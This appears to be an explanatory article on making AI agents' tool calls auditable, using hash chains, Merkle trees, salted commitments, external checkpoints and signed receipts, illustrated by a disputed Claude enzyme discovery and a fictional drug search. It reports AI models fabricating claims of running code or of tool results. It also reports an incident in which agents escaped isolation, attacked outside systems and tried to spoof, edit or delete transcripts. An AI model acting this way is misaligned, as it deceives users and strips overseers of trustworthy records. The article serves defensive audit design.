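# Auditable tool use in AI agents: recording searches, enforcing rules on queries and tracing evidence

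## What would an auditor need to know about an AI agent's search?

Auditable tool use means keeping evidence of how an AI system looked things up, in a form that outsiders can check. Many AI systems query search engines, open web pages and read databases before they answer a question, sometimes hundreds of times. The person who asked usually sees only the finished text and a few citations. Researchers have proposed ways to record each lookup so that nobody can later change the record undetected, to set rules about which queries a system may or must send, and to link a sentence in the answer to the passage that supports it. A dispute from the autumn of 2026 illustrates what such evidence could settle.

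### A disputed discovery

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system while searching the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) described the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, narrowed them to 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20. In one of these systems, the enzyme sits beside a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The layout resembles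 CRISPR, the bacterial repeat system that biologists adapted for gene editing, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group already knew of the system. A New York Times story, which also ran as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported him as saying that the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026) reports that Mestre says he described the system in 2022. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises the Times story, says he first encountered the enzymes in 2022 and reports him saying of the repeats only that his team knew of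 them "more than one year ago". The difference matters because Anthropic concedes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and presents only the array and the partner gene as new.

Hunt (2026) covered the story for CNN on 8 October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. According to Recul, Mestre told CNN that the two pieces of work were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search relied on a good deal of prior knowledge and human direction. Anthropic had already told the Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them.

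Claude worked here as an AI agent, meaning a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model decides what to request next. A tool call is a request to an outside program, together with its arguments and the response. A search query is the text or structured expression that the agent sends to a search engine or database. Retrieval is the step in which the engine or database selects and returns documents or passages. The agent's answer combines the retrieved material with what the model learned in training, but a record of tool calls covers only the retrieved material.

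With a complete and trustworthy record of those 21 hours, an auditor could still read the opening prompt to see whether anyone had told the agents to look for repeats. The auditor could also check every file and web page for the Copenhagen drafts, find when an agent first remarked on the repeats, and list any instruction that a human sent. Anthropic's own documents are somewhat unclear about how much humans contributed. According to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the lab work. The technical report, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, describes a search without human intervention and then a phase in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. The announcement gives the size of the search as 210 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the report gives 215.6 million. The difference is probably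 loose rounding, but an outsider has to rely on the company for either figure.

In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts as evidence that Claude found the ART family by looking directly at DNA sequences and recognising the unusual repeats. Transcripts are the right kind of evidence for how an agent searched. But Anthropic ran the agents and kept the transcripts, so a reader who doubts the company's account must also rely on the company for the evidence.

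Records of tool calls don't cover training. If Claude had absorbed the Copenhagen material there, it could have flagged the repeats without a suspicious lookup, and the log would look the same as one from an independent discovery. Checking Anthropic's denial would require records of the training data, which is a separate audit. Yoon and colleagues report signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence fits recognition somewhat better than recall, but it doesn't rule out that training shaped what the model treated as remarkable. The log also wouldn't show why the researchers chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, a human decision that narrowed the field before any agent started. Establishing who saw the repeats first depends on dated evidence from Copenhagen. A published commitment, a short value that fixes a document's contents now and lets its owner reveal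 the document for checking later, would have supplied a date without revealing the drafts.

### Operators, recorders and auditors

The operator is the party that runs the agent and could alter its records. The recorder is the software that writes down each tool call. The auditor is a person or program outside the operator that checks the records. In the ART case, Anthropic is the operator and controls the recorder, and the published accounts mention no auditor.

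What the recorder writes down matters as much as who controls the recorder. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calls a database and leaves a log entry with neither the query nor the returned data. The log records that the call happened, but nobody can reconstruct the call from it. Similarly, a search entry reading "searched the web, 14:02" is nearly useless to an auditor because it omits the query and the results.

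A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data, from a single word to a whole database, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives an unrelated hash, and no one has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A recorder can therefore store the hash of a confidential document instead of the document itself, as the software in *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) does. An auditor who later obtains the document can compute its hash and compare it with the recorded one to confirm that the document is identical, byte for byte, to the original.

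A digital signature identifies who signed a record, or at least which key they used. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The check doesn't show that the record is true, because an operator can sign a false statement and the signature will still verify.

Nakrani also distinguishes provenance from integrity, which people often confuse. Provenance is the chain of documents, retrievals and model outputs that led to a conclusion. Integrity means that nobody has altered the record of that chain since it was created. A company might provide a detailed account of provenance that lacks integrity, or an unaltered file that doesn't show where a conclusion came from.

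### Why the agent's own account is not enough

An auditor can't rely on an agent's own account of its steps, even though asking for one is the easiest way to learn what the agent did. The model generates that account in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the calls that took place.

Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce documented this in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). They tested an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without giving it a tool for running code, but it repeatedly claimed to have run code, sometimes on its own laptop. Asked for a large prime number, it gave a number that was not prime and described the program and primality tests it had supposedly used, though no program had run. When the user objected, the model blamed a copying error. One explanation the researchers consider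 is that o3 loses access to its earlier reasoning when a new turn of the conversation begins. It would then have no record of how it got a result, and would make up a plausible account when asked to explain it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, describes a version of the problem that is closer to search. Earlier models would make up information when a tool such as the web browser was unreliable. OpenAI reproduced the situation by disabling tools or having them return error codes, and rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it could not finish the task. In these tests, GPT-5 still deceived users sometimes, but less often than o3. The tool's error code would show an auditor that the search had failed, which the made-up answer would hide.

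Citations are an older remedy, and they help because a reader can check them without relying on the model's memory. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI described an early system of this kind in *WebGPT* (2021). They gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and the model then wrote an answer with those quotations as references. Human raters used the references to judge the answers. The researchers recognized that a sufficiently capable model would pick sources that raters find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. Raters saw only the passages the model had quoted, so they couldn't tell what it had passed over.

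Three months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind tied quotations more closely to their sources. Their GopherCite system, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), retrieved pages through Google Search and restricted the model's output so that a quotation had to appear word for word in the retrieved text. Raters judged 80% of its answers high quality on a set of factual questions, and 67% on a set of questions that call for longer explanations. The restriction prevented fabricated quotations but not misleading ones, and the researchers warned that a claim can be false even when it has supporting evidence.

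### Eight calls about Velorin

The following example helps distinguish the possible failures. Its drug, trials and calls are all fictional. Someone asks an agent whether the drug Velorin prevents strokes.

| Call | Tool | Sent | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web search | "Velorin stroke prevention" | Ten links, the manufacturer's site first |
| 2 | Web search | "Velorin benefits stroke" | Ten links, seven of them the same as in call 1 |
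| 3 | Page fetch | Manufacturer's press release | "Velorin cuts strokes by 25%" |
| 4 | Medical database | "Velorin AND stroke AND trial" | Four abstracts, all on one trial |
| 5 | Page fetch | Journal article on that trial | 60 strokes among 2,000 patients on Velorin, 80 among 2,000 on placebo; every patient had already had a stroke |
| 6 | Trial registry | "Velorin" | Three trials: one published, one still running, one finished two years ago with no results |
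| 7 | Web search | "Velorin side effects" | Ten links, mostly about bleeding |
| 8 | Page fetch | News story | A rewrite of the press release |

The agent answers that Velorin reduces the risk of stroke by 25%, and cites the journal article and the news story. The arithmetic is right, because the rate fell from 4% to 3%, which is a drop of one percentage point, or 25% in relative terms. An auditor would still have five questions.

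1. Is the record unchanged? The operator might go back to call 6 after a complaint and delete the trial without results. Integrity is the property that rules this out.
2. Did the source really say this? The recorder might have stored 60 strokes when the journal's page gave 70. Nobody has touched the record since, and it is still wrong. Nakrani is explicit that AuditWeave assumes honest recording at the moment of capture.
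3. Is anything missing? Suppose the agent made a ninth call, "Velorin no effect on stroke", which turned up a discouraging report, and the operator left that call out. The eight remaining entries can be accurate and intact. This is a question of completeness, and it is awkward to measure: Nian and colleagues concede that their own coverage metric cannot by itself tell a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded.
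4. Was the search conducted fairly? Calls 1 and 2 take it for granted that the drug works. No call in the table looks for evidence that it fails, as a challenge query would, and the agent never followed up the finished trial with no results.
5. Does the evidence support the claim? Every patient in the trial had already had a stroke, while the answer speaks of people in general. The news story adds a second citation and no second piece of evidence.

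Nian and colleagues give a different list of five questions, because they consider agents that also delete files and make payments. Their auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their treatment of policy applies well to searches. They consider only structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check against the record, and allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. They prove that if the record's format omits a field that a rule depends on, no number of logged events will make the rule decidable. For example, if a recorder kept every response about Velorin but dropped the query text, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had sent a challenge query.

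"Send at least one challenge query" is a structural policy, but "search fairly" and "cite only passages that support the claim" are not, because both require a judgement about meaning. Cryptography can help a lot with the first three questions. For the fourth and fifth, which concern fairness and support, it can at most preserve the material that somebody has to judge.

Nobody appears to have deployed a system that combines all the mechanisms. Nian and colleagues found no existing approach that covered all five of their own dimensions, and only two of those they surveyed gave records any protection against tampering. They also counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects, which they treat as a lower bound on how widely even the basic prerequisites are lacking. Nakrani, who developed AuditWeave, compared it with four established tools and standards for tracking data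 and model runs, judging each by what it was designed to do. He found that none of the four joined tamper-evident storage to a trail covering both retrieval and data processing. AuditWeave does, but it sets no rules about queries and does not check whether the captured information is true. An operator who wanted all the mechanisms would also have to add query restrictions from database security, methods for varying results from research on search engines, and passage-level citation from the work that followed WebGPT and GopherCite.

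## How can a tool call be recorded so that it cannot be changed afterwards?

An operator can always edit a file on its own disk, so no recorder can prevent changes to the log of the Velorin search. Cryptography can make those changes visible to anyone who holds a digest of the whole log, which is a short value computed from its contents. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident, and Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, cautions implementers against calling it tamper-proof. To build one, the recorder turns each call into a fixed string of bytes, hashes it together with a random number, links the hash to earlier ones, and gives the digest to someone the operator does not control.

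### From a call to a string of bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and one tool call can take many byte forms. Most agent software writes calls in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A program would treat these two lines as the same call:

    {"tool": "web_search", "query": "Velorin side effects"}
    {"query":"Velorin side effects","tool":"web_search"}

The field order and the spaces differ, so the two hashes do not match. An auditor whose database had rearranged the fields would conclude that someone had tampered with the record. Numbers cause the same problem because equal values can be written differently (25, 25.0 and 2.5e1), and so do accented letters, which Unicode can encode in more than one way. Two auditors could also check the same hash and read different queries if a JSON object contains the field "query" twice, because some programs keep the first value and others the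 last.

The usual remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that leaves only one way to write each piece of data. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON, with sorted fields, no optional spaces and a single format for numbers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format with its own strict rules instead of JSON. Sahu also signs a canonical form, but links records by hashing the exact bytes of the previous line as the recorder wrote it. An auditor can then check the links without canonicalising software, but reformatting the file breaks them.

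A recorder should also preserve the boundaries between fields when it hashes them. If it joins the fields directly, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same bytes, and therefore the same hash, as "a" followed by "bc". *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) therefore requires software to hash each policy file separately and then hash a list of the names and resulting hashes.

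### Why the hash needs a salt

With the byte form settled, the recorder can compute a commitment to the call:

C = H(label, tool, arguments, policy version, sequence number, salt)

H is the hash function. The label is a fixed text, such as "tool-call-v1", that prevents a hash made for one purpose from being accepted for another. The policy version identifies the rules in force, and the sequence number gives the call's place in the log. The salt is a new random number that the recorder generates for each call and keeps private, along with the arguments. The operator can share C immediately. If an auditor later asks about the call, the operator reveals the inputs and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash.

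A cryptographic commitment must be binding and hiding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Binding means that nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages, so the operator cannot later substitute a more flattering query. Hiding means that someone who has only the commitment C learns nothing about the message from it.

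An unsalted hash is binding, but it doesn't hide a message that people can guess. Suppose a rival company obtains the hash of a query about Velorin and knows the tool, the policy version and the sequence number. It can hash the 10,000 most plausible queries about a drug and look for a match, which takes a laptop well under a second. With a 32-byte salt in the hash, the rival would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Farley requires a salt of at least 16 bytes and recommends 32.

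Designers of agent records often hash data without a salt, a random value added to the input. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) hashes the domain, tool, operation, resource and arguments of a request without one. The paper acknowledges that its identifiers for agents do not hide their inputs as a randomised commitment would. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, advises in its guidelines on blockchains that unsalted hashes generally protect personal data too weakly for a public ledger.

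### Committing before the search or sealing after the answer

The recorder might compute C and have an outside party timestamp it before sending "Velorin side effects" to the search engine. When the results arrive, the operator can't claim the query was "Velorin safety record", because that text doesn't match C. The response doesn't exist when C is computed, so the recorder commits to it separately when it arrives.

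If the recorder seals the whole log once the agent has written its answer, the operator can't change the log after a reader complains. But the operator could still reword queries or replace results to suit the answer before the seal is applied, and the seal would then protect the edited version.

Luck and colleagues show the danger of committing late in the certification of machine-learning models. In the schemes they attack, a company commits to its model and then proves to an auditor that the model does well on a test set, without revealing the model. Many schemes let the company see the test set before it commits. The researchers forged training data so that a model honestly trained on it scored over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. The commitments and proofs still worked as designed. Six of the nine recent certification papers they examined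 were at least partly vulnerable. An operator who sees the results before committing to a search plan can likewise tailor the plan to them.

Committing to a query before running it also leaves a gap. An operator could run the query off the record, look at the results, and then commit to the query and run it again. The commitment does not reveal the first run, because it does not show that the record includes every call.

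The recorded order of events is also only as credible as the clock. Sahu points out that the time in a receipt is the signer's own reading, so an operator who keeps every commitment in-house can create them afterwards in any order. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an outside timestamp shows the digest existed no later than when it was anchored. To prove that each query came before its results, the recorder would need an outside timestamp for every call. Most designs timestamp calls in batches to save money, so an auditor has to trust the operator about the order within a batch.

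*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes recording the decision to allow, refuse or challenge an action before the software dispatches it. The record ties that decision to the canonical bytes of the request.

### Hash chains, Merkle trees and checkpoints

Separate commitments don't protect the log as a whole, since the operator could drop one or shuffle them. A hash chain links them. In *Mandato* (2026), a design that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, each record's hash takes in the one before it:

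hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of record i, and ‖ joins the two inputs. In the Velorin agent's log, call 6 is the registry search that found a finished trial with no results. If the operator deletes the record of that call, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value at call 7 that does not match the recorded one.

A chain on its own has two weaknesses. Nothing follows the last record, so the operator can remove call 8 and leave a shorter chain that still verifies. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the receipt an operator would rather hide is usually the latest. The operator can also edit call 6 and recompute the three hashes from that point on. Signatures don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key.

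An outside party can close both gaps by keeping a checkpoint, which consists of the latest hash and the number of records. If an auditor gets h₈ and the count from that party, any shortened or rebuilt log will not match them. A checkpoint stored beside the log gives almost no protection, because whoever rewrites the log can rewrite the checkpoint too.

To check a chain, an auditor must go through every record, which is slow for a large log and exposes calls the auditor should not see. A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one call without reading the others. The recorder hashes each record to make a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The eight Velorin calls give eight leaves, four hashes above them, two above those, and the root. Suppose an auditor has the root from a checkpoint and wants to confirm that call 6 is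 in the tree.

| Step | The auditor starts from | The operator supplies | The auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaf 6, hashed from the record of call 6 | Leaf 5 | The hash over calls 5–6 |
| 2 | The hash over calls 5–6 | The hash over calls 7–8 | The hash over calls 5–8 |
| 3 | The hash over calls 5–8 | The hash over calls 1–4 | The root |

If the computed root equals the one in the checkpoint, call 6 was in the log when the operator lodged the checkpoint. Three sibling hashes are enough for eight calls because 2³ = 8, and doubling the number of calls adds one more hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs about 3 kilobytes of proof.

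Leaves and higher nodes need different labels so that nobody can join two hashes from the middle of the tree and present them as the content of a record. *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, a draft of the standard for website certificate logs, puts the byte 0 in front of every leaf and the byte 1 in front of every higher node before hashing.

These techniques are older than AI agents. Brömme traces the timestamping of digital documents to Haber and Stornetta, whose method made it hard to backdate a file. Schneier and Kelsey described in 1999 how hash chains can protect log entries that a computer wrote before an intruder took it over. The largest working example is Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify its second version in *RFC 9162*. It uses Merkle-tree logs to publish the certificates that authenticate websites, so that anyone can spot suspicious certificates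 and audit the logs.

### Catching an operator who keeps two histories

An operator could give a drug regulator a log of all eight calls in the Velorin search and give a medical journal a second log that omits the registry search. Each log would have its own chain, tree and root and would pass every test above, so neither the regulator nor the journal could detect the deception alone.

Two auditors can detect whether the operator has shown them different logs by comparing checkpoints. If the operator signed two different roots for the same checkpoint number, the two signatures prove it. If one auditor's checkpoint is older, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the later tree begins with exactly the records of the earlier one. The operator cannot produce this proof if the logs have diverged.

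In practice, someone has to make the comparison. Auditors can exchange checkpoints, or independent witnesses can refuse to countersign a second version. A public ledger also works if everyone looks in the same place. Bindschaedler and colleagues treat the first root recorded under a given number as valid and a later conflicting root as evidence of misbehaviour. The rule applies only within one ledger identity, so auditors must also know from a separate source which identity belongs to the operator. Otherwise the operator could record a second history under another identity.

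*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) notes that registering a record in a public log gives the holder a signed proof that the log contains it. The paper adds that ruling out a log that shows different histories to different people also takes consistency proofs and people who monitor the log.

### What Agent Flight Recorder adds and costs

Agent Flight Recorder combines these parts in about 1,500 lines of Python. For each event it stores the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, any human approval, the action that was executed, its result, the sources the agent used, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. The proposed and executed actions are in separate fields, so an auditor can see whether the software sent the query that the model wrote. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because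 providers may forbid logging it.

The recorder chains the events and groups them into epochs, 100 events at a time in the main tests. Each epoch gets a Merkle root Mₜ, which the recorder links to the previous epoch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then writes the 32-byte value Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value to a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers that no single computer can rewrite. The pointers link each epoch to the one before it, so a missing epoch can be detected.

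Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the software on synthetic workloads, adding a layer each time. The full version took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The results give these figures as totals, although the abstract presents them as additions. Plain JSON logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full design added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it closed an epoch and the recorder had to sign a transaction, but even that delay is tolerable compared with the time a web search takes. In a small check on 38 events from real coding agents, the full version added about 14 microseconds.

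Storing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum. The researchers based this estimate on computation measured on a test network and an assumed fee level and currency price. On Ethereum itself, the cost would be $6,885 under similar assumptions. More frequent checkpoints cost more but leave less time for undetected rewriting. At one event per second, epochs of ten events leave a gap of ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95, while epochs of 1,000 events leave a gap of about 17 minutes and reduce it to 23 cents.

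The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and recorded how often the software noticed.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With roots on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log into two histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figure means that changes were detected at nine of ten positions. The miss was the final event, as expected from the known weakness of chains. Each result comes from a single run with a fixed outcome, so the results show that the code works as the mathematics predicts, but they do not give a detection rate for real attacks. The last row matters most to an auditor who distrusts the operator, because an operator who rebuilds its entire log has in effect created a fork, and the two local layers detected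 no forks.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) examines whether signed records help people catch a misbehaving agent while it runs. A wrapper around each tool hashes the arguments, forwards the call and hashes the result. A separate service then signs a receipt containing both hashes, the tool's name and the time, and small "audit agents" check the receipts against a written specification. Over 150 test episodes, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for ordinary log monitoring. Receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the actions in 85% of episodes, up from 73%. These results should be treated with some caution because the paper's text and table disagree. The text reports a 12.4% cut in detection time and a false-alarm rate below 7%, while the table implies a cut of about 45% and gives a false-alarm rate of 9%. The experiment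 also did not test whether an operator could rewrite the log.

### Where to lodge the checkpoints

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements, which differ mainly in whom the auditor has to trust.

| Where the checkpoint goes | What the auditor relies on | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside | The operator | Not applicable | None |
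| A signed digest | The signing key | Whose keys count | Negligible |
| A transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | Low |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority | Low |
| A public blockchain | The chain staying available | No common intermediary | Medium |

They recommend write-once storage for internal audits, and a transparency log or timestamping authority where the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is worth its cost when two organisations are in a dispute and had not chosen a neutral party beforehand. They did not build the alternatives and test them side by side, so the cost column is a judgement. The parties must still arrange access to the evidence, because the blockchain preserves only the 32-byte root. If the operator loses the underlying records or refuses to hand them over, nobody can reconstruct them from the root.

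In most audits of a search, the auditor is a regulator, client or publisher known in advance, so a timestamp is probably enough. Mandato's basic version uses ordinary timestamping authorities, and its target version uses providers with a special status under EU law, whose timestamps and seals carry a legal presumption that the checkpoint is intact.

Checkpoints must also be stored where the agents cannot reach them. Brömme describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped isolation during cybersecurity tests and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. They also documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. A checkpoint stored out of the agents' reach would have exposed later changes to any transcript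 that the recorder had already sealed, though it would not have stopped the attack.

### Showing an auditor one call

A full log of searches can expose a patient's illness or a company's plans. Agent Flight Recorder therefore splits each event in two. The event record holds a sequence number, the tool's name, the time and a hash of the payload. The payload holds everything else, including the query and the response, and the recorder encrypts it and stores it separately. The chain and trees cover only the event records, so an auditor can check the integrity of the log without reading the queries. The paper does not describe a salt in the payload hash. Without one, someone could test guesses at the payload against the hash, although a full payload is harder to guess than a bare query because it includes the response.

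The operator can show an auditor call 6 and nothing else by handing over the key for that call. The recorder derives an epoch key from a master secret and the epoch's number, then derives a key for each event from the epoch key and the event's identifier. These steps cannot be reversed, so an auditor with the key for call 6 cannot work out the key for call 7. The auditor can still decrypt the payload of call 6, compare its hash with the event record and follow the Merkle path to the root.

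This protection depends on the auditor accepting keys for single events. If a court orders the operator to surrender an epoch key, the recipient can derive every event key under it. With 100 events per epoch, a question about one event would then expose 100 payloads. Surrendering the master secret would expose every epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the problem at the epoch level and suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work. Such a proof could show that an event satisfied a rule without revealing the payload.

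Farley's optional, finer-grained scheme makes each field of a receipt a separately salted leaf in a small Merkle tree. To show an auditor which policy applied to call 6 without revealing who ordered the search, the operator could hand over only the policy field, its salt and the sibling hashes.

### Deleting data from a log that only grows

Privacy law can require an operator to erase a person's data, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure. The usual compromise is to keep the data outside the log and record only a salted hash of it in the log. The operator can then delete the data and the salt. The remaining hash still allows the chain to be verified but should no longer be traceable to the person.

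The EDPB accepts part of this reasoning. In guidelines finalised in July 2026, it prefers a ledger entry that only proves that some data existed, with the data itself stored elsewhere. But it also treats encrypted data and salted hashes as personal data in their own right. It is more favourable to "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, because they become useless once the operator deletes the data and the secret that opens them. A salted SHA-256 hash does not meet that standard, since it hides the message only from attackers with realistic computing power. Elsewhere the EDPB advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in hashed form at all, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier passage. The law firm Slaughter and May complains in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the text still doesn't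 settle when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

An operator can reduce the risk by submitting only the root of a large batch, as Agent Flight Recorder does, and by setting a retention period for the event records as well as the payloads. The EDPB rejects the idea that data, including identifiers, may be kept for as long as the ledger exists.

Deriving keys from an epoch key makes deletion harder. If the operator destroys only the key for call 6, anyone with the epoch key can derive it again. The operator has to re-encrypt the epoch's other payloads under new keys if it wants to keep them, and then destroy the epoch key. Independent random keys for each event would avoid this, but the operator would have to store many more keys.

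After erasure, an auditor can still use the log to verify that a sixth call took place and that nobody has altered its record, but no one can read the query. An operator could therefore use a deletion request to justify removing an embarrassing search. If each deletion were logged as a new event, with its date and legal basis, the auditor could at least question it.

### Receipt formats at the IETF

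The formats above are incompatible, so an auditor would need different software for each operator. Several people have proposed common formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post and which lapse after six months unless renewed. Posting a draft does not imply endorsement. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) is typical. The IETF's page for it lists it as an individual submission with no intended status as a standard.

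A receipt in these drafts is a signed record of one action, which an auditor can verify offline. The drafts differ in which moment they record. Farley's main receipt records that a gateway checked a call against a policy and allowed or refused it. It doesn't show that the tool then ran, and Farley warns auditors not to read it that way. Sahu's receipt records what the agent attempted and whether it succeeded. An IETF draft for an "Agent Action Capsule" is designed around this difference between what an agent was permitted to do and what it did. In another IETF draft, the user signs the limits of the agent's authority and publishes them to an append-only log before the agent gets control.

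xkumakichi's format lets the caller sign the receipt along with the party that ran the tool. A false receipt would then need both of them to cooperate, provided they are truly separate. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, maps receipt fields to legal duties, including the logging rules in the EU's AI Act.

Toraman's and Munoz's drafts build on SCITT, an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in transparency logs, which was published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) also builds on it and gives the log to an independent custodian, which most directly addresses the operator's control of the log. That version of the draft expired on 15 October 2026.

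Most of these formats keep sensitive content, including search queries, out of the receipt. Farley forbids raw tool arguments but allows an unsalted hash of the tool's input, with an optional preview of its first 256 characters. Search queries are usually shorter than that, so the preview would reveal the whole query. Even without the preview, someone could guess the query and check the guess against the hash. An operator who wants to hide its queries and still prove them later would have to use Farley's salted fields.

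## How can an auditor tell that a source really returned what the record says?

In call 5 of the Velorin search, the operator's recorder might have stored 60 strokes among patients on the drug when the journal's page reported 70. The placebo group was the same size and had 80 strokes, so the change would double the apparent reduction in strokes from 12.5% to 25%. The record would still pass every integrity check. To catch the substitution, an auditor needs evidence from someone other than the operator about what the journal's server sent.

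| Arrangement | What the auditor relies on | What the source has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The source signs its responses | The source and its signing key | Install signing software |
| A notary joins the web connection | The notary | Nothing |
| A proxy in protected hardware fetches the page | The hardware maker and the proxy's program | Nothing |
| The search provider proves its computation | Mathematics, given a collection the provider has fixed | Fix its collection and generate proofs |

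These arrangements can show what a source returned, but not that it was correct. A journal that misprinted its own results would pass.

### A signature from the source

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt. In his protocol, Sello, the receipt contains the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and response. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a public log. If an operator changed 70 to 60 in the response, it would no longer match the hash in the journal's receipt.

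The cryptography adds little overhead. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes, however long the response. Someone who steals a service's key can forge and backdate receipts, so Sello uses the log's own clock to decide which receipts came before the key was revoked.

The obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026 because services have no reason to issue receipts. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly notes that a hospital's signature would prove that a medical record is authentic, but the hospital would need more than an ordinary web server to provide it. Sello also requires the agent to present an authorization token, which suits a subscription database better than an open web page. A service that colludes with the operator can also sign a false receipt.

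### Why a saved web connection proves nothing

An operator cannot prove what a website returned just by saving the encrypted connection. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from an open-source project that builds software for authenticating web data, explains why. Almost every website uses TLS, the cryptographic protocol behind "https". When a browser connects, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on a shared secret key. Each message then carries an authentication code computed from its contents and the key.

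The browser can rely on the code because only the browser and the server have the key, and the browser didn't write the message itself. An auditor can't rely on it, because the operator also has the key and can compute a valid code for a response that the server never sent.

TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a transcript to a screenshot. No calculation done after the connection closes can make the transcript convincing, so a witness has to take part while the connection is open.

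### A notarised connection, step by step

A notary is an outside service that witnesses the exchange for people who will check it later. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) use TLSNotary's software to authenticate an agent's calls, and call the resulting evidence a web proof. They assume that the operator may swap models, alter inputs and fabricate outputs, but that the websites and services behave correctly. A web proof for the journal article would work as follows.

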